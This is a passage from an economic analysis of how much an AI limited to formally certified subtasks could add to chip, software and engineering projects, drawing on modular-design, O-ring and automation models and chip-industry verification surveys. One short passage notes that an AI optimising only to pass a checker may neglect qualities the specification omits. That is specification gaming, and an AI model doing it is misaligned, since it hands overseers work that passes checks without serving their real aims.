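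The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred designs from copies of one AI might resemble each other, in which case they would be worth fewer than a hundred independent attempts. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which makes spectacular successes very rare. If some attempts are vastly better than the rest, as happens with inventions, extra attempts are worth more than calculated.

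### Is the test a certificate?

The model assumes that designers can tell which attempt is best. Clark and Baldwin (2002) say in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* that once designs exist, people can rank virtually all of them by outcome, at least against others that do the same job. A certificate shows only that a design meets its specification, so a hundred certified designs could differ widely in value.

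For some modules, people can rank designs using only pass-or-fail checks. They can ask an AI for a circuit that multiplies correctly with fewer than 1,000 logic gates, then for one with fewer than 900, and keep lowering the limit until the AI fails. This works for speed, size and power consumption if the checker can calculate them and someone has decided how much speed is worth a given amount of power.

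Other modules have no such score. Baldwin's example of repeated substitution is the spreadsheet, where Lotus 1-2-3 replaced VisiCalc, followed by Quattro Pro and then Microsoft Excel. Buyers tested these programs by using them, and a proof that a spreadsheet adds correctly would hardly have distinguished one from another. Baldwin also writes that designers devise the tests that determine which designs survive. An AI that did only certified subtasks would leave that work to people.

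A small change to the formula accounts for imperfect tests. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between a checker's score and the design's true value to the project, so that ρ = 1 for a perfect test and ρ = 0 for a useless one. If people choose by the score, the first term becomes ρσ√n × Q(k). With ρ = 0.5 and 100 cheap attempts at each module, the modular design with few links is worth about €177 million. That is far less than €428 million but more than the €64 million from a perfect test and expensive attempts, so a mediocre checker might be very useful.

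However, the correlation between score and value may break down if the designer aims at the score. Circuits that people design for speed tend to be sensible in other ways because engineers care about more than what the specification mentions. An AI that works only to pass the checker may neglect those other qualities. People would then have to add them to the specification, so Wentworth's objection would apply again.

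### Tests on software

Sullivan and colleagues (2001) applied the option model to Parnas's index program. They extended the usual dependency table, which lists every design decision along both sides and marks where one depends on another, and then valued Parnas's two designs. The results agreed with Parnas's expert judgement, which is reassuring, but this was one small program, and nobody observed what either design was worth in use.

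MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007), in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, studied six major releases of a commercial software product over 15 years, during which it grew from 156 source files to 2,756. They treated one file as dependent on another if it called a function there. They counted both direct and indirect links, since a change in one file can affect another several steps away. Some files formed a densely connected core, while others had few links in either direction.

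Core files were much more likely than files with few links to survive into the next release. Between the second and third releases, 148 of 189 core files survived, but only one of the 24 files with few links did. Between the third and fourth, only four of 357 core files disappeared. MacCormack and colleagues also looked at surviving files that gained links for reasons other than files being added or removed, which they treat as a sign of extra maintenance. In the fourth release, this happened to 66% of core files and 7% of files with few links. New files also had fewer links than old ones.

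MacCormack and colleagues conclude that the core files survived mainly because they were hard to change. Another possible explanation is that the files were simply good or important. MacCormack and colleagues agree that they were probably more important, but argue that this would have given developers more reason to improve and replace them. Their conclusion fits the role of Z in the model, though the study measured links and survival, not value. The study also covers only one product, and they report that similar analyses of other software gave effects of different strength.

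The counts suggest how much of a program an AI could replace without disturbing the rest. In the fifth release, 2,022 of the 2,434 files (83%) had few others depending on them, directly or indirectly, so someone could have replaced any one of them with little effect elsewhere. But most of the program relied on the remaining files, which were presumably worth more than their number suggests. Their design dated largely from the early releases, when the developers knew least about what the product would become.

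### Designs cut in the wrong places

In the invented example, even the design with many links becomes worthwhile when each attempt costs a hundredth as much. Its net value goes from a loss of €26 million to a gain of about €338 million. This is because the designers know about every change that a new module forces on the others, and pay for each change once. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, studied what happens when designers don't know about the links.

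They simulated companies that each face 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions really fall into five modules of six, with strong links inside the modules and a few weak links between them. Each decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1, which changes whenever that decision or one that affects it changes. A company's performance is the average of its 30 numbers and starts at around 0.5.

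The designers don't know the true boundaries. They divide the decisions into equal modules, and Ethiraj and Levinthal varied the number of modules from one to 30. In each round, the team responsible for each module picks one of the module's decisions at random and reverses it if this would improve that module's performance. All the teams act at once and ignore the effects on other modules. The results are averages over 100 runs.

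After 100 rounds, companies with the correct five modules had reached 0.680. Those with a single module, whose one team tried one change per round, had reached 0.663. Those with 30 modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and had hardly improved since the tenth round. Dividing the decisions into three or six modules was not significantly different from dividing them into five, so small mistakes did little harm. The single-module companies kept improving and reached 0.685 by round 1,000, so the correct division made improvement much faster but did not lead to a higher level in the end.

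In the simulated companies with 30 modules, each change passed its own module's test, but the changes kept undoing each other, so more attempts would not have helped. An AI limited to certified subtasks would have the same problem if people divided a project badly, because it could meet every specification without improving the whole. However, the simulated designers never learn from this. Real engineers would notice that the product wasn't improving and look for the missing link, much as Kasper's engineers should have done with their gap mechanism.

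Ethiraj and Levinthal also let ten companies copy whole modules from each other whenever the other's version performed better. When companies only copied, having too many modules did less harm than having too few. When they also made their own changes, the five-module companies reached 0.718, and each extra module lowered performance by 0.0075 on average, compared with 0.0059 for each missing module. Ethiraj and Levinthal advise unsure designers to err toward too few modules. Copying alone most closely resembles people choosing among finished modules. Ethiraj and Levinthal found it hard to think of a real company that works only this way, but an AI that supplies complete modules for people to pick from might come closer.

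Their real example is Intel's Itanium processor. Its designers split the chip into modules and gave them to separate groups. When the project's leaders first put the modules together in 1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. The modules kept growing as the groups refined them, and Intel had to switch to a new manufacturing process. Engineers then sped up the slowest signals by slightly changing modules, but these changes disrupted other modules and forced several hundred people to redo work. At an estimated cost of $5 billion, Intel and its partner Hewlett-Packard could afford to pursue only one design.

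A checker could have enforced a limit on the area of each module, and probably on the delay of each signal. But someone would have had to divide the available area and time sensibly before the groups knew how much they needed. The Itanium project shows only that capable, well-funded engineers failed to do this in advance, not that it was impossible.

### Baldwin's later doubts

More than 20 years after the book, Baldwin explained why hardly anyone had used its methods. To find the modules in a system, a company has to list the decisions and ask its staff which ones depend on which. Staff often don't realise what they know about these dependencies, and the work takes them away from their jobs. Most companies therefore let their systems grow and discover the dependencies when something breaks. A company also can't map a system this way until it has a detailed design or a working prototype.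 The cost of finding the dependencies is part of A in the model, and Baldwin now considers it large.

Her second difficulty is estimating σ. Traders estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but versions of a disk controller have no market prices. Practitioners kept asking, "where do we get sigma?" Baldwin writes that she avoided the question for 15 years, hoping for a quick solution, but none turned up. The model can therefore show why splitting a design might be very valuable, but not how valuable the split was in any particular project. The factor of 25, for example, is not an estimate of what System/360 earned.

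The book also described six basic moves, such as splitting a module or substituting a better one, and gave a formula for the value of each. Baldwin now calls the moves "a bust" as a theory of how designs evolve. Designers think of changes in groups, because one change may be worthless without another. In that case, the changes may not have the separate values that the formula adds up.

In her later work she avoids the problem by distinguishing essential components from optional ones. Butter, sugar, eggs and flour are essential to a basic cake, which can't be made if any of them is missing. Icing and candles are optional, since each adds something to a cake that is already worth eating. The sum in the option model suits optional components because their contributions can be added. The values of essential components can't be added this way, because each contributes nothing to the cake if another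 is missing.

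## The view that the two kinds of work cannot be valued apart

In Baldwin's example, a cake needs both eggs and flour, so nobody can say what share of its value comes from the eggs. Some economists think engineering work has the same problem. They think the value of cheap certified parts depends on how much other work goes with them and on what happens to the people who used to make the parts.

### When qualities multiply

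In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modeled a product that requires many tasks. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and the product's value depends on all the qualities multiplied together, so one task done at quality 0 makes the others worthless. The theory is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

A hypothetical phone is worth €100 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The chance that its architecture is sound is 0.5 and the chance that all its parts are good is 0.8, so its expected value is €40 million. The company would lose all €40 million if either the architecture or the parts were missing. If each kind of work is valued by what the company would lose without it, the two together are worth €80 million, which is twice the phone's expected value.

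Valuing improvements doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the company raises the architecture to 0.9 and the parts to 1, which takes the phone's expected value from €40 million to €90 million. If the parts improve first, they add €10 million and the architecture then adds €40 million. If the architecture improves first, the parts then add €18 million. Nothing about the phone determines which order is right.

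In the model, perfect parts would raise the phone's value by 25%, however good or bad the architecture is, because the parts were already at 0.8 and cannot go above 1. So a company can work out what better parts would do for a given project even if it can't say what share of the value the parts account for.

Kremer's qualities are fixed in this example, but people can do a task better by spending more time on it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. Suppose a designer has ten hours for two tasks, and each hour adds 0.1 to a task's quality. Five hours on each give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task at 0.5, no better than she did, she can bring the second up to 1, and the product doubles to 0.5.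 Even if the machine does the first task at only 0.3, the product rises to 0.3. An AI's certified blocks could therefore improve the chip even if they were worse than the ones engineers would have designed.

The doubling holds only if the tenth hour helps as much as the first. If quality grows with the square root of the hours, the machine that matches the designer raises the product by only about 40%. The designer must also be able to do the second task, which is doubtful when the first is circuit design and the second is choosing a product.

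Gans and Goldfarb conclude that nobody can judge automation one task at a time, because automating one task changes the value of automating the next. Firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can also rise when machines take over part of a job, since the remaining tasks become more valuable. Jones (2026) gives the example of radiologists in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans, though demand for scans could have grown for other reasons.

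### The gain when part of the work becomes free

Quality cannot exceed 1, but a company can use as much of a cheap kind of work as it likes. Economists measure how well more of one kind makes up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution, e. If e is 0.5 and block work becomes 10% cheaper relative to everything else, a company uses about 5% more of it relative to everything else. If e is 0, the proportions never change, just as a car always needs four wheels for one body.

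Suppose a project uses B units of block work and R units of all other work. The usual formula for its output Y is

Y^(−p) = a × B^(−p) + d × R^(−p), with p = (1 − e)/e

where a and d are constants. When e lies between 0 and 1, p is positive, and B^(−p) shrinks towards zero as B grows. The first term therefore measures how far a shortage of block work holds the project back. If the company has divided its budget sensibly, that term's share of the total equals s, the share of costs that goes on blocks.

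Now an AI supplies unlimited block work for nothing. The first term disappears, and 1 − s of the original total remains:

(new Y)^(−p) = (1 − s) × Y^(−p)

Raising both sides to the power −1/p shows that output has grown by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

This assumes that the people who used to design blocks now do nothing. If they all move to the remaining work and are equally good at it, R grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output grows in proportion, since nothing else limits it any more, and the whole gain becomes

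(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the first formula for a whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if e is 0.5, and by less than 1% if e is 0.3, the value they prefer. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they assume is a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19% if e is 0.3 (their draft rounds this down to 18%). The second formula, whose exponent also appears in their paper, gives the rise in output per worker as people move into the tasks that machines can't yet do, if people are equally good at every task.

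The two formulas can give very different results. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports another calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and output rises by only 19%. The first formula gives this figure for s = 0.5 and e = 0.2. With the same values, the second gives up to 2.4 times the original output, so the 19% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the replaced workers contribute nothing afterwards.

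In the invented chip project, s is 0.55.

| Elasticity e | Gain if freed people stay idle | Gain if they move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |

The 2.2 in the top row comes from Brooks's arithmetic, 100 engineer-years divided by 45. The 1.0 beside it means the company designs no more chips than before but no longer has to pay for the other 55 engineer-years. Which column applies depends on whether the company can turn block designers into architects or use their wages to hire architects. If good architects are scarce, the left column is closer to the truth.

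In the lower rows, the company substitutes free block work for some of the other work. It might ask for faster or smaller blocks, or try many more versions of each. Brooks wrote as though e were close to 0. In Baldwin and Clark's model, the best attempt keeps improving as the number of attempts grows, so the gain from free parts has no upper limit. Much of the dispute between the first two views can be restated as a disagreement about e.

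The formula also shows why measured shares mislead. Before the AI arrives, 10% more block work would raise the chip project's output by about 5.5%, and 10% more of the other work would raise it by about 4.5%. Afterwards, more block work adds nothing, and 10% more of the other work raises output by 10%. Someone measuring value at that point would find all of it in architecture and integration, even if free blocks had just multiplied output by 4.9.

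Something similar has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip today holds 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and related technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 predicts this fall. The share had risen from 3.7% during the late 1990s, which their model can explain if firms were then moving many new tasks onto computers. But if such moves also affect the share, its later fall is a weaker test of the elasticity.

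Jones and Tonetti's other evidence for e = 0.3 comes from studies of how easily machines replace labour. One review of many studies puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits, because a firm that replaces workers with machines is partly changing who does a task, which is easier than doing without the task. None of these studies measures how well extra circuit design makes up for poor chip architecture. The value of e in the chip project is therefore a guess, and the table's results depend on it.

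*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stage of electric motor production where one operator ran a circuit-board dipping machine, soldered cables by hand and inspected the finished motors. After a robot took over the soldering, the stage's time per motor fell from 319 seconds to between 160 and 176, which raised its throughput by 81% to 99%. But making a motor takes 3,197 seconds altogether, so the estimated rise for the whole process was only 4.7% to 5.2%. Extra soldering cannot replace the other parts a motor needs, such as its shaft.

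### The cost of specifications

The assumption that blocks take no engineering time is an idealisation, because somebody has to specify them. The invented project already includes 10 engineer-years of specifications, but a proof requires a more formal and complete statement than a human designer does. If the extra specification work takes 30% of the time that the blocks used to take, it adds 16.5 engineer-years. The project then needs 61.5 engineer-years instead of 45, and the gain at e = 0 falls from 2.2 times to 1.6 times.

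For other values of e, let c be the cost of the formal specifications as a fraction of the certified work's original cost. If people can move freely between jobs, the gain is

(s × c^(1 − e) + 1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

| Cost of formal specifications, c | e = 0 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 times | 3.1 times | 4.9 times |
| 10% | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
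| 100% | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |

The large gains at e = 0.5 came from using far more block work, which makes sense only if block work costs almost nothing. With specifications at 30%, for any value of e, the chip project gains a factor of between 1.6 and 1.8, so measuring the cost of specifications would be more useful than measuring the elasticity.

The gain vanishes if formal specifications take as long to write as the blocks took to design, as Wentworth expects when he says that specifying code formally is at least as much work as writing it. But this would have to be true of nearly every block, not just on average. Suppose specifications take 10% of the original time for half of the block work and 190% for the other half. The average is 100%, but the company can give the AI only the first half and let people design the rest as before, which saves about 25 engineer-years,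 a gain of 1.3 times.

The table also understates the benefit of repeated attempts, because it adds the cost of a new specification whenever the company uses more block work. A company that writes one specification for a multiplier and asks for a hundred designs that meet it pays for the specification only once.

### Jones and Tonetti on the past and the future

Formulas with a fixed s don't allow for machines taking over more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much this mattered in American history. For each industry, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list at least 100 tasks that the industry has always needed and that people could in principle do. They then asked it how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and about 80% in 2023, taking over roughly 2% of the remaining tasks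 each year.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a task that people were still doing in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. With e = 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is at least 57%.

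This is the most important historical evidence for the weak-link view. Machines that kept improving at a fixed set of tasks would have added little, because output would have depended more and more on the tasks left to people. If engineering works the same way, an AI that keeps improving at today's checkable blocks will soon add almost nothing, and later gains will have to come from making more kinds of work checkable.

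The measurement is fragile, though, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call it "heroic". If machines took over tasks at only half the rate that ChatGPT reported, Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they give no figure for the lost growth.

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over tasks in research as well as in production, so new ideas and automation speed each other up. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If all machines improve as fast as those of the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's later slides, from May 2026,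 show a faster version of this second case, with growth reaching 13%.

A model that predicts infinite income no longer describes anything real. The slow growth in the first case is more instructive, because rapidly improving machines do most of the economy's tasks for decades and it still grows at nearly its old rate. Jones explains, in terms close to Bob's in Yudkowsky's dialogue, that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

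### Whether the weak links stay weak

Critics of these forecasts mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that the bottlenecks will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that an idea in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim their research at their bottlenecks. He adds that the model assigns each task to either a machine or a person, although people often do tasks together with AI. He proposes extensions without building them, and concedes that defeating a model requires offering another one.

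Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) goes further, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The blogger expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, in which case the economy would be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Most of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore about timing, particularly how soon robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person.

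This second reply hardly applies to an AI limited to certified subtasks. An unrestricted AI could take over architecture once it was better at it than people, but a restricted one cannot do so until somebody finds a way to check architecture. Until then, people remain the weak links, however capable the AI becomes.

Coey's reply still partly holds under the restriction, because people can direct their own efforts at the bottleneck. A chip company with free blocks and too few integration engineers might accept bigger and slower blocks that connect in a simple, uniform way. If that cut integration in the invented project from 20 engineer-years to 10, the gain at e = 0 would rise from 2.2 to 2.9 times. The company would be using blocks less efficiently to save scarce engineering time, which is another form of substitution. The AI could also help inside the bottleneck by answering exact questions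 for the architects, such as whether any arrangement of the blocks fits within a given area. Customers who want the smallest and fastest possible chip would limit how far the company could take either method.

### When checking is the scarce work

In the models so far, a task costs nothing once a machine can do it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that cheap output is worth little until somebody has confirmed that it is right. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They use the two costs to divide work into four zones.

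| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A circuit with an exact specification belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, while an AI's proposal for a whole new product belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, because nobody could judge it before selling the product. Catalini and colleagues think early uses of AI such as chat, images and short pieces of code caught on because people could check the results in seconds. They expect firms to move into the Runaway Risk Zone anyway, because each firm keeps the gains from unchecked work while others bear much of the risk. A company that used only certified answers would have to compete with these firms.

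Their assumption that people do the checking is least convincing for certified work, since a small program can check a long proof quickly. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI breeds false confidence because the two may share blind spots, but this objection doesn't apply to a proof checker that follows fixed rules. Confirming that the specification expresses what people want still takes a lot of human time. In the chip project's terms, the cost to verify is mostly c, and it will stay tied to human time unless people find easier ways to read and test specifications.

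Catalini and colleagues also describe two ways in which the supply of human judgement might shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work has fewer experts later, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Today's experts also record what they know in forms that help train their replacements. The first problem directly affects the second formula, which assumes that freed people can move to the remaining work and do it well. If engineers learn architecture by designing blocks for ten years, the formula might hold for the present generation of block designers and fail for the next. Prencipe raised the same worry about writing specifications in a study of engine makers, but Catalini and colleagues present it as a prediction of their theory, and how quickly the effect would appear is an open question.

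### Chains of tasks

If checking takes a lot of effort, people can save some of it by checking less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that all have to be completed, so e is 0. Its example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. An AI can do the middle three steps, and the data scientist then checks only the report. The paper calls this an *AI chain*. Checking the report takes the same effort however many earlier steps the AI has done, but each added step lowers the chance that the AI got everything right.

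It can make sense to give an AI a step that people do better, because one check can cover several steps. Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person two hours. Checking the AI's work takes one hour, whether it did one step or all three, and the AI tries again whenever the check fails. It succeeds 90% of the time at the first and third steps but only 40% of the time at the second. If each step is checked separately, the second needs an average of two and a half hours of checking, so it is faster for the person to do it by hand, and the whole job takes about 4.2 hours on average. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the end result, the AI succeeds about 32% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9), and the job takes about 3.1 hours on average.

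The share of steps an AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how much it will save. Ten consecutive AI steps can share one check, but ten scattered among human steps need a check each. Improvements in AI may also have little effect for a while, then suddenly change who does what once a long chain of AI steps becomes worthwhile.

If an AI does only certified subtasks, giving it larger ones would save people work on specifications, since checks run by a program take almost no effort. If the AI designs ten small circuits separately, people must specify all ten. If it designs a whole arithmetic unit, people need to specify only what the unit does, and the AI can decide how to divide up the inside. Some of the architecture would then move into the certified part, and c would fall. This works only where the larger unit has a short and complete specification. Likewise, the person in the three-step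 example has to be able to spot an early mistake from the end result alone. Ought's judges couldn't do that with the film reviews when the decisive evidence was missing.

Demirer and colleagues compared their model with ratings of which tasks AI can help with and records of what people delegate to Anthropic's Claude models. They took the order of tasks from two sources, a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had written down in sequence and a language model's ordering of the tasks in each occupation. In both orderings, AI did neighbouring steps far more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the steps next to them. AI also did a smaller share of the work in workflows where the steps it could help with were scattered than in workflows with the same number of such steps in clusters.

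These results fit the theory, but they don't rule out more ordinary explanations. Neighbouring steps often use the same software and files, for example, so someone who opens an AI tool for one step may keep using it for the next. The data also show who did the steps, but not how much faster or better the finished work was.

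## How much of the cost of chips, networks and software goes on architecture and integration

Every gain calculated for the hypothetical chip project depended on the assumption that a checker could confirm the work done in 55 of its 100 engineer-years. Companies rarely publish such a split. The available figures come from consultancies, surveys by firms that sell design tools, and a few academic models. Most of them combine architecture with other work, or count the checking of single blocks together with the testing of whole products.

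### What an advanced chip costs

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, divides a chip project into product definition, architecture, circuit design, verification and validation. Verification means checking the design before manufacture, mostly by simulating it. Validation means testing the finished chip under extreme conditions.

The most quoted cost split comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov reports its estimate for a fairly large chip on a 2nm process in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. Software accounts for about $314 million (43%) of the total and verification for about $154 million (21%). The remaining 35% covers architecture, block design, layout and everything else, so architecture's share must be smaller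 than that.

The estimate is for a company that owns no earlier designs or code and develops everything itself, and almost no such company exists. IBS has also revised its numbers heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* compares two IBS charts, which put a 16/14nm chip at about $310 million in 2014 and at $106 million in 2018. The later chart put a 5nm chip at $542 million, and a similar cut would bring that down to around $280 million. Innovium, a startup that designed three generations of chips, had raised $402 million in all and still had $145 million in cash when Marvell bought it in 2021.

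Other estimates are lower still. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes startups that built 7nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software. The consultancy Semico Research forecasts an average cost of $12.2 million by 2027 for advanced multicore chips, but that average includes old and cheap processes. Even so, according to Semiconductor Engineering, the IBS figures are the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs.

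Assuming that a company designs everything from scratch probably distorts the split as well as the total. A company that reuses blocks and code saves on the work that an AI could most easily certify, so architecture and integration would make up more of its smaller total cost. However, reuse doesn't necessarily leave a company paying mostly for integration. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips assembled from several smaller dies, includes a case where three of four dies are already in mass production and the fourth is new. When the company makes few of the new die, the one-off cost of designing it and preparing to manufacture it dominates, although the new die is only 25% of the silicon.

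*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) models the one-off cost of a chip that does a single task in a data centre, along with the servers and software needed to run it, at late-2016 prices. Anyone can inspect the model's inputs. The table gives the results for a 16nm process. Front-end work is everything up to a tested description of the circuit, and the model prices layout separately, by the number of logic gates.

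| Task of the chip | One-off cost | Share spent on masks | Front-end work, person-months | Server and cloud software, person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining Bitcoin | $6.5 million | 88% | 9.5 | 4 |
| Mining Litecoin | $6.4 million | 89% | 15 | 4 |
| Running neural networks | $8.6 million | 66% | 30 | 9 |
| Converting video | $10.1 million | 56% | 24 | 11 |

SemiAnalysis estimates that a set of masks, the stencils used to print a chip's layers, costs more than $10 million for 7nm, and expects up to about $40 million for 3nm. Even if engineering were free, it could reduce this cost only by sparing the company a second set.

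The software that connects the chips to the data centre accounts for 21% to 31% of the person-months in the last two columns. The front-end column combines specification, block design, integration and functional tests, so even this unusually open model doesn't isolate the cost of integration. Khazraee and colleagues timed their own front-end work on the two cryptocurrency chips and estimated it for the neural-network chip. All four chips are also easy to integrate, because each repeats one unit across a simple on-chip network.

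Their paper also includes a rare measurement of what the arrangement of parts is worth. For each manufacturing process, they looked for the number of accelerators per chip, the number of chips per server and the voltage that gave the lowest lifetime cost for a given amount of computing. They then moved the best 250nm chip to 16nm with the same number of accelerators, adjusting only the voltage and the circuit board. Although the accelerators did the same job in the same way, the lifetime cost was 2.1 times that of the best 16nm arrangement for Litecoin, 3.7 times for Bitcoin and 6.7 times for video. An arrangement one generation old usually cost only 5% to 8% more.

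Architecture can therefore matter a great deal while taking up little of the budget, especially when nobody has reconsidered it for a long time. Henderson and Clark found the same with Kasper's gap mechanism. But Khazraee and colleagues found the best arrangement by calculating the cost of many combinations, and a program could do this for designs proposed by an untrusted AI. This piece of architecture became checkable once somebody wrote a formula for its cost. The result is only as accurate as the formula's assumptions about heat, electricity and prices, and people still had to decide that a special chip for converting video was worth building.

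### Engineers' time

Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and verifying chips, has tracked the industry since 2007 in a survey with the Wilson Research Group. The latest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), is based on responses from 604 people, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which buyers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification took roughly half of project time. In 2018, the average for custom chips was 53%, according to Siemens' *Part 8* on that year's survey.

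The two numbers are not strictly comparable because Siemens EDA recruited survey participants from industry mailing lists until 2022 and has used a sample provider since 2024 (*Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, 2026). Still, verification took about half of project time under both methods.

The newest count of engineers by role is from 2022. According to Siemens' *Part 8* on that year's survey, the average project at its busiest had about as many verification engineers as design engineers, and processor projects often had five verification engineers for each design engineer. Between 2007 and 2022, the number of design engineers per project grew by about 2.7% a year and the number of verification engineers by 6.2% a year. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification.

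Together these figures suggest that verification takes about three-quarters of the combined time of designers and verification engineers, and more than 90% on a processor project with five verification engineers for each designer. This is consistent with the finding that verification takes half of project time, because a project can spend half its calendar on verification with most of its staff involved. But the survey counted people at their peak, which overstates verification's share if many verification engineers join late. It also didn't count architects and software writers in either group.

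In the invented chip project, checking blocks, integrating them and testing the whole chip took 45 of 100 engineer-years. Real projects seem to spend more. How much of this work an AI could take over depends on whether engineers are verifying single blocks or the whole chip, and none of these figures separates the two. Siemens reports that projects that spend very little time on verification generally assemble already verified blocks, while projects that spend a lot often have many new ones. This suggests that testing the assembled chip is not most of the work, since projects made from old blocks would otherwise presumably need nearly as much verification as the others.

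Verification engineers spend 47% of their time debugging, according to the chip industry site SemiWiki, which reported on a talk about the 2022 survey. A block that comes with a proof needs no debugging against its specification, but people may still have to debug the specification itself.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing split. Suppose a project has equal numbers of design and verification engineers, the designers divide their time as they did in 2022, and all their design work is on blocks. Block design then takes about 25% of the engineers' total time and verification about 75%. The table uses the formulas for e = 0, which assume that extra block work can't replace any other work and that freed engineers move to the remaining jobs.

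| Share of verification that concerns single blocks | Share of the engineers' time a checker could confirm | Gain with free specifications | Gain if specifications take 30% of the original time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 44% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Three quarters | 81% | 5.4 times | 2.3 times |

An AI limited to certified subtasks could help chip designers a little or a great deal, depending on a figure that the industry's best-known survey doesn't include.

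### Why finished chips fail

A company that finds a serious fault in a manufactured chip has to correct the design and make the chip again, which engineers call a *respin*. For about 20 years, around 30% of projects needed no respin. The share was 24% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) that it then fell to 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026.

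The fall since 2022 may be exaggerated, because the recruitment of respondents changed and the 2026 sample included many people working on processors and AI accelerators. Frank Schirrmeister, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers budget for as many as four respins. Foster argues against any single explanation for the fall and says that the study doesn't establish a cause.

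The reported causes of failure lie in both checkable and uncheckable work. About half of the failures in the 2022 survey involved logic errors, most often caused by design errors. Many of these were probably faults in a block that a proof could have ruled out. Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, caused respins in nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates, and proof methods built for digital logic are hard to apply to them. Engineers also often complained that specifications were wrong, incomplete or still changing.

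Schirrmeister, citing the 2024 survey, attributes 70% of respins to "design errors due to changes in the spec". This is a second-hand reading, and the figure may combine two causes, since Siemens' 2022 account lists design errors and specification problems separately. If the 70% were all due to spec changes, it would strongly support Brooks and Wentworth, because most failures would then come from the specification, where a proof can't catch them.

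Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) makes the most direct case for integration. It argues that a product can fail because of how architecture, firmware, power use and workloads affect each other, even when every block is correct, the formal proofs go through and the software starts up on a simulated chip. Different teams may own the two sides of such an interaction, or nobody may have stated it before the chip came back from the factory. The argument is plausible, and it resembles the case of the family whose lights went out, but Siemens gives no count of how many respins began this way, and it sells tools for testing whole systems.

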